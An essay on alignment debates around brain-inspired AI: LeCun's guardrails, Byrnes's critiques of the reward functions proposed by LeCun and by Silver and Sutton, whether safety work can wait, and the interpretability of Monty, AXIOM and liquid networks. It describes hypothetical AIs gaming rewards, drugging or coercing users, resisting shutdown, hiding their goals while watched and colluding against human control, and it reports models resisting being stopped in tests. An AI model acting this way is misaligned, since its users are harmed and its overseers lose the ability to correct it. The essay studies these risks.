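LeCun argues that his machines are controllable because they act by searching for the best way to meet an objective, and people choose the objective and the guardrails. According to a transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he told an audience in Paris that such systems would be "controllable and safe by design", which he contrasted with the fine-tuning that developers use on language models. He also thinks foresight itself makes machines safer. Brown University (2026) quotes him as saying that acting without being able to predict the consequences might be dangerous.

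In August 2025, LeCun responded to Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, who had urged researchers to give AI something like a maternal instinct. LeCun called this a simplified version of his own proposal, which was to build AI systems that could act only to achieve goals people had set, and only within guardrails, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"*. The most important guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy, but there would also be many simple ones. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports two of his examples, not running people over and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

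LeCun described these guardrails as the AI equivalent of instincts or drives in animals. In 2019, he and Zador had argued that AI's lack of evolved drives was a reason not to fear it. He later argued that machines will be safe because engineers will give them the right drives, which puts him closer to Byrnes than to Hawkins on what work safety requires.

LeCun has since left Meta and is executive chairman of AMI Labs, a startup developing this kind of system. It hopes to sell its systems for factories, robots and healthcare, where a mistake could injure someone. On its home page, AMI Labs lists "controllable and safe" among the systems' four properties and says they will plan their actions subject to safety guardrails. The page describes where guardrails fit into a plan but doesn't define them.

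The simple guardrails seem feasible because engineers can measure the distance between a knife and a person and test whether a robot keeps to the limit. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun expects AI to be safe by construction and compares the risk to that of flying. But aircraft engineers can state what they want to prevent and can measure altitude and airspeed, whereas nobody has an instrument for measuring empathy or submission.

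The 2022 design also has two weaknesses that a guardrail alone wouldn't fix. First, a separate module, the configurator, adjusts the weights in the cost for each task. A hard-wired guardrail gives little protection if its weight can fall close to zero, so engineers would have to hard-wire its weight too. Second, planning is slow, so LeCun lets the actor learn habits by imitating plans the machine has already worked out. The actor can then go straight from perception to action without using the world model or the cost, much as people drive a familiar road. In that case the guardrail protects a bystander only if the habit reflects it, and a habit may fail in an unfamiliar situation.

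### Why the cost is hard to write

Byrnes agrees with much of this architecture and says it could lead to controllable, kind machines, but he objects that nobody knows what to write in the intrinsic cost. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* starts with three drives LeCun suggests for it: hunger, pain and curiosity. A robot that dislikes a low battery has a reason to make sure people can't refuse to recharge it. Avoiding pain gives it a reason to gain power over anyone who might damage it, and curiosity gives it a reason to escape a dull job. Removing these drives wouldn't solve the problem, because the machine may need curiosity to learn, and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create the same incentives.

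LeCun also suggests drives that would favor people, such as enjoying their company and praise and disliking their pain. He describes these drives only briefly, so Byrnes had to guess how they might work. In Byrnes's version, paid workers watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with people, whether they are joyful, whether it is in their company, whether anyone is praising it and whether anyone is in pain. Engineers combine the scores, subtracting for pain, and train a neural network to predict the result for new frames. They then freeze the network and make it part of the intrinsic cost.

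A terrible situation could earn an excellent score. Byrnes imagines a machine that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin, so that they are always nearby, joyful, free of pain and grateful. He argues that LeCun has given no strong reason to think the machine wouldn't do this, though he accepts that it might never develop that goal, just as most people don't seek out heroin.

The network would also have to judge situations unlike any the workers had scored, and the critic would have to predict the costs of plans unlike any the machine had tried. Both will make mistakes, and the search for a low-cost plan tends to find them. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans, of which 100 are dangerous and also quicker than all the safe ones. A guardrail that catches 99% of dangerous plans will miss about one. A random choice among the plans that passed would have about a 1 in 900 chance of picking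 it. But the planner chooses the lowest-cost plan that passes, so it will pick the dangerous one almost every time the guardrail misses one.

LeCun's idea of using many guardrails would help. If a second guardrail also misses 1% of dangerous plans, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, only 1 dangerous plan in 10,000 gets past both. Usually, none of the dangerous plans among the planner's 1,000 would get through. But if a more capable planner compared a million plans, with the same share of dangerous ones, about ten would. A guardrail that works well in tests can therefore get worse as the planner improves, even if nobody changes the guardrail. Adding a second guardrail would also help less if both relied on the same cameras and world model, because their mistakes would probably not be independent.

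LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside intervention must be able to change the intrinsic cost, because otherwise the machine's behavior might drift. Yet in his 2019 exchange with Russell, he said that designers would leave themselves a way to add terms to the objective. A fixed cost would leave the machine stuck with any errors its designers made at the start. But if people can change the cost, they need to be sure that the machine won't change it itself or prevent them from doing so.

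The fairest defense of LeCun is that he wrote a vision paper, which only sketches each component. Byrnes anticipates this defense and compares the paper to a plan for engineering a new intelligent species that covers the species' attitude to humans in a few sentences. He would halt the rest of such a project until someone had solved that part. A halt goes too far for the robots LeCun can build now, because people can unplug them. Byrnes's argument is more persuasive for the machines LeCun hopes to build eventually, because their designers can't assume that a solution will be ready in time, or that one exists.

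### Rewards from the world

David Silver and Richard Sutton prefer a reward function that keeps changing. Silver led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning, which is trial-and-error learning from reward. Reinforcement learning is also central to Byrnes's account of the brain. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton predict that machines will surpass people by learning mainly from their own experience, over months or years, as animals do.

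Silver and Sutton want to base rewards on what actually happens, using signals they call grounded. When developers ask an expert whether a cake recipe looks good, the machine can't discover anything that the expert fails to appreciate. It can make such discoveries if people bake the cake and report whether it was tasty. Other possible grounded signals they list include profit, exam results, energy consumption and carbon dioxide levels.

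A single signal would make a poor goal for a general-purpose machine, so they propose a neural network that selects and combines signals to suit the user. The reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and daily steps for a user who wants to get fitter, or on exam results for one who is learning Spanish. Users also report how satisfied they are, and the network uses their answers to adjust the combination. The machine therefore learns at two levels, using a lot of measured data to pursue the current reward and a little human feedback to improve that reward.

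Byrnes replies that a capable machine could earn more reward by controlling the measurement than by helping the user. If the reward counts steps on a fitness tracker, the machine could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. It could drug the user to make her sleep longer, or force her to exercise and prevent her from switching it off. The Spanish tutor could bribe the examiner. The tutor could also accumulate money and make copies of itself, since these might be useful for teaching Spanish over five years.

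In his view, adjusting the combination doesn't help if every available combination has this flaw. He calls a reward function with a hundred adjustable weights a "100-dimensional snake pit". Silver and Sutton mention another option, treating human feedback as the machine's only real objective, but the machine would then gain by pressuring people into giving good feedback. These examples assume a machine with a lot of freedom. A fitness app that can only send messages can't drug anyone, though it might still learn to flatter its users. But Silver and Sutton describe machines that act on their own in the real world and find strategies that people wouldn't think of.

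### Correcting the reward in time

Silver and Sutton's best answer is that people don't have to get the reward right the first time. They suggest that in the well-known story of a machine that turns the world into paperclips, signs of human concern could change the machine's reward long before it used up the Earth's resources. People do this with one another, as when a manager changes a sales target after seeing employees game it. On a DeepMind podcast, Silver added that a machine whose overall goal was human well-being would detect people's distress and adapt. He said he didn't claim to have the answers and that the idea needed an enormous amount of research.

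Byrnes accepts that developers can correct today's machines. They train a machine, see what it does, switch it off if they don't like it, change the reward and try again. He expects this to keep working, and to keep producing impressive and profitable systems, until machines can plan well enough to treat the developers' corrections as an obstacle. Such a machine would behave well while people were watching. So a long run of successful corrections, though good evidence about machines that can't anticipate them, is weak evidence about machines that can.

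Silver and Sutton acknowledge several risks, and some of these weaken their argument that people can correct a bad reward. They say that machines acting alone for long periods will give people fewer chances to intervene, and that machines that don't reason in human terms may be harder to interpret. Both would make correction harder, because people have to notice a problem while they can still do something about it. Silver and Sutton also count it as a safety benefit that such a machine could learn to work around broken hardware, but the same skill could help it work around a safety interlock.

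They suggest one more safeguard, which doesn't depend on the reward. AI might not be able to improve itself very quickly, because experiments in the physical world take time, and even a drug designed by AI needs trials. That seems right for medicine, but it is less reassuring for software, where a machine can try something and see the result in seconds.

Another option is to reward only short-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. A machine with no long-term goals has little reason to gather money and power. Byrnes notes that some of Silver's colleagues at DeepMind were studying a related technique, MONA, because they worried about effective long-range strategies that people don't understand. Silver and Sutton regard such strategies as a main attraction of their approach. Byrnes finds MONA too limiting and regretfully agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will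 probably need long-term goals.

Byrnes still thinks that a safe reward function probably exists. Some people are both extremely capable and kind, so something in the human reward function must make kindness rewarding for its own sake. Nobody yet knows how that part works, but he is quite sure that it is nothing like a weighted list of heart rates and exam results.

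## The claim that safety work can wait

Researchers who don't know how to write a safe reward function could start looking for one now or wait until they have a brain-like machine to test it on. Dileep George, who now leads Astera's AGI research, has defended something close to waiting. He expects people to have time to deal with problems as they come up, though he doesn't deny that AI could be dangerous, and he signed the Asilomar AI Principles, a 2017 statement on developing AI for everyone's benefit.

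### What George said

George explained this view while he was still at Google DeepMind, in an interview with the podcaster Daniel Faggella titled *Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor*. He said that someone could build an intelligence that made people obsolete, but he saw no reason to and didn't want to. "We are building this for the service of humanity," he said. He also argued that AGI will develop gradually rather than infinitely fast, so if it starts to cause trouble, people will notice and adapt.

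He may have held this view since at least 2015, when the Washington Post published his opinion piece *Killer Robots? Superintelligence? Let's Not Get Ahead of Ourselves*, though newspaper editors often write the headlines. The Thousand Brains Project has also said that its system is far from dangerous.

The case for waiting is stronger than the one George made in the interview. Safety engineers learn a lot from testing, and they can't test a machine that doesn't exist. Someone who follows Numenta's work made this argument to Byrnes, using the example of human cloning. Scientists agreed to restrict it only after they had cloned several other mammals, so they could base their decision on experience.

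Byrnes agrees that safety research will get easier as people learn more about AGI, and easier still once they have code to run. But he has argued since at least *A case for AGI safety research far in advance* (2021) that much of the work can't wait that long, and he later wrote George a long reply.

### How much warning is enough

Suppose a safe reward function would take 15 years of research, and people will get a clear warning 5 years before brain-like machines become dangerous. If researchers start when the warning comes, they will finish 10 years too late, so they have to start 10 years before it. A gradual arrival of AGI is enough only if it is slow compared with the time the solution takes. Byrnes compares George's point about infinite speed to saying that a flame-retardant jumpsuit should be enough protection against a supernova because a supernova isn't infinitely energetic.

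Byrnes guesses that people would get only zero to two years of warning if they waited for an obvious sign, such as a new kind of system that solves problems language models can't. In the example, researchers would then have to start 13 to 15 years before that sign appeared.

George expects so little time partly because a new kind of algorithm works worse than existing ones for most of its development, so hardly anyone pays attention to it. He has compared language models to airships and researchers like himself to the Wright brothers. If he is right, his work will look unimpressive until shortly before it overtakes everything else, and nobody will worry about it until then.

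Another reason is that the chips, software and engineers that now serve language models could quickly switch to a better algorithm. The machine also wouldn't need twenty years to reach adult competence, because it could read much faster than a person, and ten copies could talk to ten people at once and then combine what they had learned. Byrnes thinks training it from scratch to that level would take months rather than years.

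These are good reasons to doubt that the warning will be long, but two years is still a guess. A new algorithm might impress everyone and then need years of further work before it could run a factory or evade the people in charge. In an online debate with Byrnes, which appears in *All of Steven Byrnes's Comments + Replies*, Yarrow Bouchard thought it extremely unlikely that a new approach could go from conception to AGI within seven years. Bouchard cited LeCun's 2024 estimate that his own research plan would take "at least a decade and probably much more", which means at least 12 years counting from LeCun's 2022 paper.

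Byrnes thought the chance of AGI arriving within seven years of an impressive demonstration was closer to 50-50, and pointed out that the 12 years help only people who started preparing in 2022. Bouchard replied that the LeCun example was never meant to settle how far ahead people should prepare. LeCun's and Byrnes's estimates could both be right, because LeCun's starts from an idea and Byrnes's from the demonstration. If safety work takes 15 years, even someone who started when LeCun published his paper might finish three years after AGI arrives.

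A better reply on George's behalf is that research may go faster later. Suppose researchers work three times as fast once they have a brain-like system to experiment on. Five years of warning would then be enough for work that would take 15 years at today's pace, and nobody would need to start early. With two years of warning, they would get through only 6 years' worth, and the other 9 would have to be done beforehand.

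Byrnes doubts that experiments would speed up alignment research that much. Doctors have many cancer patients to study, and cancer is still hard to cure. He says some approaches to alignment need a system that behaves well in situations very unlike its training, which machine learning researchers have long tried and failed to achieve. Others might require a complete wiring map of a human brain, which he thinks is decades away. AI systems could help with the research, but they could also speed up the development of AGI. One of Byrnes's readers suggested that even a clumsy language model might be good enough to develop a better architecture within a year or two.

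The calculations so far assume that people know how long the research will take and when the danger will arrive. Byrnes thinks it is a terrible idea to wait until the time left equals the time the research needs, because nobody will know either number until it is too late. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), he put superintelligent brain-like AGI 5 to 25 years away, though he said it might be sooner or later. If the research takes 15 years and the machines are 25 years away, researchers can wait 10 years. If the machines are 5 years away, they should have started 10 years ago. Starting too early wastes some money and effort, but it reduces the risk that people will face a dangerous machine without a solution.

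### Whether people would notice and respond

George also assumes that the danger will be visible as it grows. Byrnes replies that prisoners planning a breakout usually wait until they expect to succeed, rather than starting with a feeble attempt and then making slightly better ones. A machine that understood its situation could likewise cooperate as long as that served its goals, so the danger could increase for years without causing any more trouble.

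This requires a machine that is already quite capable and patient. Less capable machines may try something and fail, which would give people the kind of warning George expects. In tests, some language models have already resisted being stopped, and people noticed. But developers who respond by training a model until it no longer resists may have changed its goals, or only taught it when to hide them.

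In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan defends a position close to George's. He thinks people can build up defenses step by step as they meet stronger versions of a problem, using stronger AI to help. His discussion partner worries that powerful, misaligned systems might cooperate to undermine human control, so people couldn't rely on some AIs to restrain others. Narayanan expects an early warning, and says that if none comes, the most likely reason is that people weren't doing enough. But then safety work can't all wait for the warning, because someone has to decide in advance what would count as one and build the tests that could detect it.

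People also have to act on the problems they see. Byrnes lists problems that have long been obvious and severe but remain unsolved, including climate change and the threat of nuclear war. Even an agreement may not be enough, since the Soviet Union ratified a treaty against biological weapons in the 1970s and secretly continued a huge program to develop them. He admits that he cherry-picked these examples, so they show only that people sometimes fail to fix an obvious problem.

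The response to ozone depletion is a good example for George's side. In 1987, governments agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, only two years after scientists reported a hole over Antarctica. But chemists had worked out in 1974 how those chemicals could damage ozone, so when the hole was found, governments already had an explanation and knew what to restrict. People can respond quickly to a warning, but it helps a great deal if the research has already been done.

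Byrnes also worries that people will respond to small problems with the wrong solution, patching each one and concluding that AGI causes only minor faults. Commentators made a similar mistake in early 2020 when they compared the number of COVID deaths so far with deaths from flu, even though they could see that COVID cases were growing exponentially.

### Keeping AI as a tool

George's hope that AI will remain a tool depends on what other people do with it. Byrnes asks whether AGIs will eventually found and run almost all companies. He likes the idea of human founders who turn to an AGI for advice, but he doesn't expect that arrangement to last. If a machine could run a company as well as the best human founder, someone would eventually use copies of it to start 100,000 companies. No human employee could follow what all those machines were doing. A company that checked its machines' decisions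 would be slower and would lose business to a competitor that checked less.

A law could require a human director, but the director might approve whatever the machine decided. Byrnes's argument is less convincing for a hospital than for a software company, because patients can sue and regulators can demand to know who made a decision. Still, competition might push many companies to give up human oversight even if most people would prefer to keep it.

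George's intention to build a tool therefore limits only what he builds himself. It would do little to restrain others who could use the same algorithm, and McCaleb says George's division will follow Astera's commitment to open science.

### What researchers could do first

Byrnes wants researchers to learn how to give a brain-like machine good motives before they work out exactly how the cortex learns. He calls this differential intellectual progress. He doesn't ask George to stop working on AGI forever, or to support government limits on training large models, a policy neither man is enthusiastic about.

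Byrnes takes the first nuclear reactor as his model. Enrico Fermi worked out how to control a chain reaction, with control rods among other things, before he finished building the reactor and without having to wait for one to run out of control. Byrnes suggests that researchers study how the brain's steering subsystem guides the cortex before anyone finishes a fast artificial cortex.

The example supports early safety work, but it also supports early experiments. Fermi's team first built smaller piles of uranium and graphite that couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and measured how neutrons behaved in them. Those measurements let physicists predict what a larger pile would do. Researchers can build small learning systems with simple reward functions today, but nobody has equations that predict how such a system's motives will change once it can make long plans and understand its own situation.

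George could reply that the right motives may become obvious once people understand the cortex. Byrnes strongly believes they won't, and says George's kind of research will do basically nothing to help with alignment. He thinks innate drives come from the steering subsystem, so studying the cortex in more detail won't explain them.

That seems too strong, because Byrnes himself didn't know how anyone would find the pattern that the Mars robots' Judge has to reward. Somebody who knew how an artificial cortex stores its ideas would have a better chance of finding it. So some alignment work probably depends on the details of the learner. But this doesn't justify postponing the rest, since researchers can study which innate drives make people kind without a finished artificial cortex.

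### The cost of studying a machine nobody builds

Early research can also be wasted. Byrnes wrote a long critique of LeCun's architecture soon after LeCun published it, although he doubts the architecture will lead to AGI. If it doesn't, anything he learned that applies only to that design will be of little use. Research on what to put in a reward function is less likely to be wasted, because the same question arises for Hawkins's Judge and for the machines Silver and Sutton want to build.

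Byrnes thinks a 10% chance of catastrophe, or even 1%, is enough reason to prepare. He compares the opposite view to leaving a space heater next to the curtains because it might not burn the house down. Suppose early research on brain-like AGI costs $100 million, there is a 10% chance anyone will build it, and the research has a 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe if they do. The research then has a 1 in 200 chance of preventing a catastrophe, so it is worth the money if the catastrophe would cost more than $20 billion, and one that threatened everyone would cost far more.

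Whether the researchers should work on brain-like AGI also depends on what else they could be doing, which is harder to judge. Suppose there is a 90% chance that language models will lead to AGI instead, and that the same people would then have a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe if they had worked on language models. Their overall chance would be 0.9%, compared with 0.5% for brain-like AGI, so on these invented numbers they should work on language models. But if that field were so crowded that the 1% fell to 0.3%, their overall chance would be 0.27%, and brain-like AGI would be the better choice. This is a good argument for having a few people work on brain-like AGI early, and a weaker one for moving a large part of the field to it.

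### George since joining Astera

George doesn't seem to have made any public statement on safety since he became Astera's head of AI in February 2026. McCaleb made the promise of aligned AGI. Byrnes had earlier said he couldn't recall George ever discussing what would motivate an AGI, and McCaleb didn't answer that question in his announcement either.

McCaleb hopes that brain-inspired architectures will be "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive," but a machine could perceive the world much as people do and still pursue goals they would hate. The work he lists for George's division includes learning continuously, remembering efficiently and working out which actions led to a reward. A colleague who came with George from DeepMind will develop world models for long-range planning. These projects would help a machine pursue a reward, but McCaleb doesn't say who will decide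 what the reward is.

Astera accepts part of Byrnes's case for planning ahead. Its *AI Safety* page says that some paths to advanced AI are probably safer than others, and that finding out whether a brain-like approach is much more or less risky could steer the whole field in a safer direction. Such a finding could influence what people build first, but only if Astera makes it before the approach works well enough for others to copy.

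## How brain-inspired systems are said to explain themselves

A brain-like system might be less risky if people could read its reasoning before it acted. This might also help with the Mars robots, because an engineer who could find the pattern that represents a finished settlement could have the Judge reward it. Several brain-inspired groups say their systems are explainable by design. For example, in a forum post, *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*, Viviane Clay says that Monty, the Thousand Brains Project's software, is very explainable "in its current iteration", and that this helps people find errors and add safeguards.

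### How Monty recognizes a mug

Monty's basic unit is the learning module, modeled on the cortical column, a small circuit that repeats across the neocortex. A module stores each object as a set of points in a reference frame, a coordinate system attached to the object. Each point records a location, the way the surface faces and curves there, and features such as color. Anyone who plots the points for a mug will see its rough shape.

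To recognize an object, the module keeps a list of hypotheses. Each one combines an object, a rotation and a place on the object where the sensor might be, and has a score for the evidence so far. When the sensor moves, the module shifts the place in every hypothesis to match and compares what the sensor detects with the points stored near that place. The score rises if the shape matches and falls if it doesn't. A matching color can also raise the score, but the wrong color can't lower it, since a heart symbol is still a heart when painted blue.

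*Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay et al., 2025) traces how Monty recognizes a mug. The example here is simpler and uses invented scores. The right shape adds 1, the wrong shape subtracts 1, and the right color adds 0.5. The module knows a red mug, a red bowl and a soup can with a white label, and it stops when one hypothesis is at least 3 points ahead. The table gives the best score for each object.

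| Position of the sensor | Mug | Bowl | Soup can |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the curved red side | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Straight up, on the rim | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| On the handle | 4.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

The mug and the bowl are tied at first. The bowl then loses a point because it is too shallow to have a rim that high, but the can still fits fairly well. To decide between the mug and the can, the module lines up its stored mug with its stored can and finds the point on the mug farthest from any point on the can. That point is on the handle, so the sensor moves there next.

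An inspector can see what the sensor detected, how each score changed and why the sensor moved. If Monty mistakes the mug for a can, the inspector can tell from the record whether the sensor never reached the handle or the stored model of the mug lacks one. A missing handle in the model is easy to fix by showing Monty that side of the mug, because learning about one object doesn't change the stored points for the others. When Leadholm and colleagues taught Monty 77 objects one at a time, its accuracy fell only slightly as the number of objects grew.

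Modules can also work together by voting. Suppose one module's finger is on the rim of a mug and another's is on the handle. The first module uses the distance between the fingers to calculate where the second finger should be under each of its hypotheses, and sends the results as votes. The second module raises the score of a hypothesis only if a vote matches both the object and the finger's location on it. An inspector can trace the final answer back to the modules whose votes supported it.

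Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty in a simulator on 77 household objects. It correctly identified 98.6% in familiar rotations, and 73.1% when the researchers added noise, used new rotations and made every surface the same blue. After training, it had about 4 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a system has learned. The tests measured how well Monty recognizes objects, but not whether seeing its evidence scores helps people predict or correct its mistakes. Monty tracks thousands of hypotheses, and the published example shows the evidence for only three objects, so someone had already selected what a reader needed to see.

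### Agents with named beliefs

Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023) make a similar claim about active inference agents in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*. Most of them worked at the research lab of VERSES, a company that develops such agents. Each agent has a generative model, a set of probabilities that describes how hidden facts about the world cause what the agent observes. Engineers label these facts and write down which outcomes the agent prefers.

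Suppose a kitchen robot starts out 80% sure that a cup is full. Its model gives a full cup a 10% chance of feeling light and an empty cup a 90% chance. The robot lifts the cup, and it feels light. The probability that the cup is full is now

(0.80 × 0.10) ÷ (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 0.31.

The robot prefers full cups, so it pours more coffee. If the cup was already full and the coffee spills, an inspector can check each number in the calculation. She may find that the robot's weight sensor reads full cups as light 40% of the time. With that number corrected, the same calculation gives 0.64, and the robot might not have poured.

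Albarracin and colleagues say that having an explicit model "dissolves the explainability problem", though they mean for someone fluent in such models. For everyone else, they propose an agent that reports on itself. One level of the agent would choose actions, a second would treat the first level's conclusions as data and direct attention, and a third would track where that attention was. A language model would then put all this into ordinary sentences. But they call language models black boxes, so the robot could give a fluent but wrong account of the spill. An inspector could check the account against the 0.31 only if she could read the model without the account's help. The paper is a proposal and reports no task, system size or user test by which to judge it.

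The written preferences seem most useful for safety, since neither Monty's scores nor a steering command shows a machine's ultimate goal. But even a perfectly readable preference can leave out a danger. Russell's coffee robot would have a value of 1 for delivered coffee and no preference about off switches, so an inspector could tell only from its plans that it might disable its own.

### What VERSES built next

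VERSES researchers later built an agent whose plans people can see. In *AXIOM*, Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025) trained it to play ten simple video games from the pixels on the screen, with 10,000 steps of practice in each. It groups pixels into objects, sorts the objects into types, and describes their movement with a few patterns such as falling or bouncing. It also learns which situations lead to reward. AXIOM needed at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 420 million for DreamerV3, a leading neural-network system. It had a higher average score than DreamerV3 in seven of the ten games.

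AXIOM's designers didn't specify what the objects in a game were, but they did decide that every object would have a position, a color and a shape. This let them draw what AXIOM had learned on top of the game. In one game, a red patch at the bottom of the screen shows where AXIOM predicts it will lose points, which is where the player misses the ball. They could also draw where it predicted the objects would be over the next 32 steps.

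A display like this might show that a robot was about to disable its off switch. But AXIOM compares between 64 and 512 imagined futures before each move, in roughly a quarter to half a second. No person could read them all, so another program would have to check them, and it could miss dangerous plans just as LeCun's guardrails could.

Heins and colleagues also came close to testing whether readability helps people correct a system. Halfway through a game, they changed the objects' colors. AXIOM treated the recolored objects as new types and had to learn again how they behaved. The researchers knew which part of the model used color, so they had it identify objects by shape alone. This let it keep what it had already learned and restored its performance. The result is decent evidence that a readable design can help a system's designers. But they knew in advance what would change, and they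 didn't measure how hard the same correction would have been in another system.

### Nineteen neurons that steer a car

The best-known claim of this kind concerns a 2020 driving system designed to keep a car in its lane. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues modeled the system's controller on the nervous system of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*. The controller has only 19 neurons and 253 connections, and it turns 32 input features into steering commands. The researchers trained it on recordings of people driving around Boston.

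In IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), Hasani said his team could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision. One way to do this is to plot each neuron's activity against the steering angle. If a neuron is active only when the car turns left, for example, it probably helps with left turns. The team also mapped which parts of the camera image mattered most and found they were the curbside and the horizon.

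But the controller receives only the 32 features, which a separate vision network extracts from the image. That network contains most of the system's 75,000 parameters, and nobody named the features it produces. If it mistook a shadow for a curb, the 19 neurons would show how the mistake reached the steering wheel but not why it happened. IST Austria describes tests of how the car coped with noisy images, but no tests of whether people could use the neurons to predict what the car would do.

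Two of the controller's designers, Hasani and Daniela Rus, later worked with Wang, Xiao and colleagues on a more systematic way to interpret small networks. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (2022), they concede that watching neurons alongside sensor data can be "extremely inefficient and tedious". They instead fit a decision tree to each neuron to get rules such as "this neuron responds strongly when the pendulum is left of center and moving slowly". Three scores then measure how consistently a neuron follows its rules and how distinct its role is from those of other neurons.

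These scores are computed without asking anyone to use the explanations. Wang and colleagues checked whether networks with better scores also had simpler explanations, judged by the size and complexity of the rules. On simple control tasks, one score had a moderate correlation with simplicity, between 0.43 and 0.51. The correlations for the other two were close to zero, between −0.15 and 0.16. Even the better score indicates only that the rules are short, which doesn't guarantee that they are easy to use.

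Hasani, Lechner, Rus and Alexander Amini, another of the controller's designers, later founded Liquid AI, a company named after the type of neuron they had used. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes language models with between 350 million and 8.3 billion parameters, so even the smallest is more than 4,000 times the size of the driving system. The company ran an automated search for the best architecture that included liquid networks among the candidates, but the search chose a mixture of short convolutions, which combine neighboring pieces of text, and attention, which is standard in language models. It compared designs on quality, speed and memory use, but not on how easily people could inspect them. The result is little evidence about whether small liquid networks are readable, but it does show that having the same builders wasn't enough to carry this readability over to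 the company's larger models.

### Testing an explanation

Monty, AXIOM and the driving controller are all legible to some degree, meaning that people can look at a system's parts and tell what they represent. Their makers have supported this mostly with pictures and examples, rather than by testing whether the explanations help people predict what the system will do or fix it when it goes wrong.

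Legibility has some value even without a test. Monty's evidence scores determine its answer, so they can't be a plausible story made up afterward, as a language model's account of its own reasoning can be. It remains uncertain whether people can make good use of the scores.

Researchers could find out by showing one group of people the scores from Monty's first few steps in recognizing an object and another group only a video of the sensor, then asking both groups to predict whether Monty would get the object right. The choice of objects would matter a great deal, because someone who always predicted success would be right 98.6% of the time on the easiest test. On the test with noise and blue surfaces, that figure would drop to 73.1%, which leaves room for the scores to help. Driving has a similar problem, because anyone who can see the road can usually predict which way the car will steer.

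A second experiment could test whether the readout helps people correct the system. Researchers would delete the handle from Monty's stored model of a mug, or damage one of the driving controller's connections, and measure how long people took to find the fault with and without the readout. They would need to recruit people who hadn't built the system, since its builders might find the fault from memory.

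### When a system has to choose its own parts

These systems are readable partly because they are small and partly because their parts correspond to things people already have words for. A more capable system would probably lose the advantage of being small. Monty uses about 52,000 parameters per object, so a household robot that stored 100,000 objects the same way would have about 5 billion. An inspector could still look up a single object, such as a mug, but nobody could check everything the robot had learned.

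Leadholm and colleagues expect future versions to merge models and reuse parts. That would save space but make corrections riskier. If mugs, suitcases and doors all shared one stored handle, someone who corrected the mug model might also change the door model.

The names are also likely to disappear. In the main tests, the researchers told Monty which object it was learning, so the label "mug" came from them. Monty can also learn without labels, in which case an inspector might find "object 41" and have to plot its points to see what it was. AXIOM's types already have no labels. Its designers chose the properties that make those types easy to draw, but they call this a limitation and want future systems to discover such basic assumptions from data. If they succeed, the system may divide the world in ways that people have no words for. Albarracin and colleagues' language model would then have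 to invent the names as well as the sentences, and an inspector would have much less to check them against.

Clay's qualification "in its current iteration" matters because Clay and colleagues describe Monty as a simple first version and expect later systems to be more sophisticated, which could make them harder to read. Even if later systems store objects as plainly as Monty does, their representations of abstract ideas could be hard to interpret. According to the Thousand Brains theory, the brain uses reference frames for abstract ideas in mathematics and society as well as for objects. A person can recognize a mug from a plot of its points, but it is hard to imagine what a plot of "fairness" would look like, or how anyone would notice that part of it was missing.

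## Whether biological plausibility makes a system easier to interpret

What a system learns can be complicated even when its learning rule is simple. Researchers in many brain-inspired programs think the cortex uses much the same learning procedure throughout. Understanding that procedure would explain how a machine built the same way learns, but a safety inspector needs to know what the machine has learned and what it is planning to do.

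Hebbian learning, a rule from neuroscience, is usually summed up as "neurons that fire together wire together." In one version, the connection between two neurons grows by the product of their activities, so activities of 0.5 and 0.8 strengthen it by 0.4. That calculation is easy to check, but after billions of them, the strength of each connection depends on everything the system has experienced. Someone can therefore understand the rule without knowing what a particular system has learned.

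*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) describes a brain-inspired language model from the company Pathway that uses a form of this rule. Three equations define how the model works. But even a small version has about 25 million learned numbers (768 for each of its 32,768 neurons), and a reader can't tell from the equations what any of those numbers means.

Biological plausibility could still help if it changed what a system learns. Each neuron in the brain connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, and long connections use energy and space. A network trained under similar limits might organize its knowledge in a way that people find easier to understand.

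### A chip that neuroscience couldn't explain

Engineers might also be able to study a brain-like machine with the methods neuroscientists use on brains. Mineault and colleagues list this among their proposals for making AI systems easier to interpret, and they also want neuroscientists to borrow interpretability methods. But it is hard to know how well these methods work, because nobody has a correct account of how a brain works to check the results against.

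Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscience methods on a chip that engineers already understood, the 3,510-transistor processor from an early Atari game console. Another team had photographed the chip and worked out how every transistor was connected, which allowed an exact simulation. The simulated chip could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which Jonas and Kording treated as its behaviors. They hoped to arrive at the explanation computer science students learn, in which the chip reads an instruction, decodes it, does some arithmetic and stores the result.

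An analysis of the chip's wiring sorted its transistors into several types. Some of these types matched real roles, such as storing information, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the analysis fell far short of explaining how the chip computes.

Jonas and Kording then disabled transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. These do simple jobs such as helping to add numbers, and one game happened to depend on them, but a researcher might have mistaken some of them for transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

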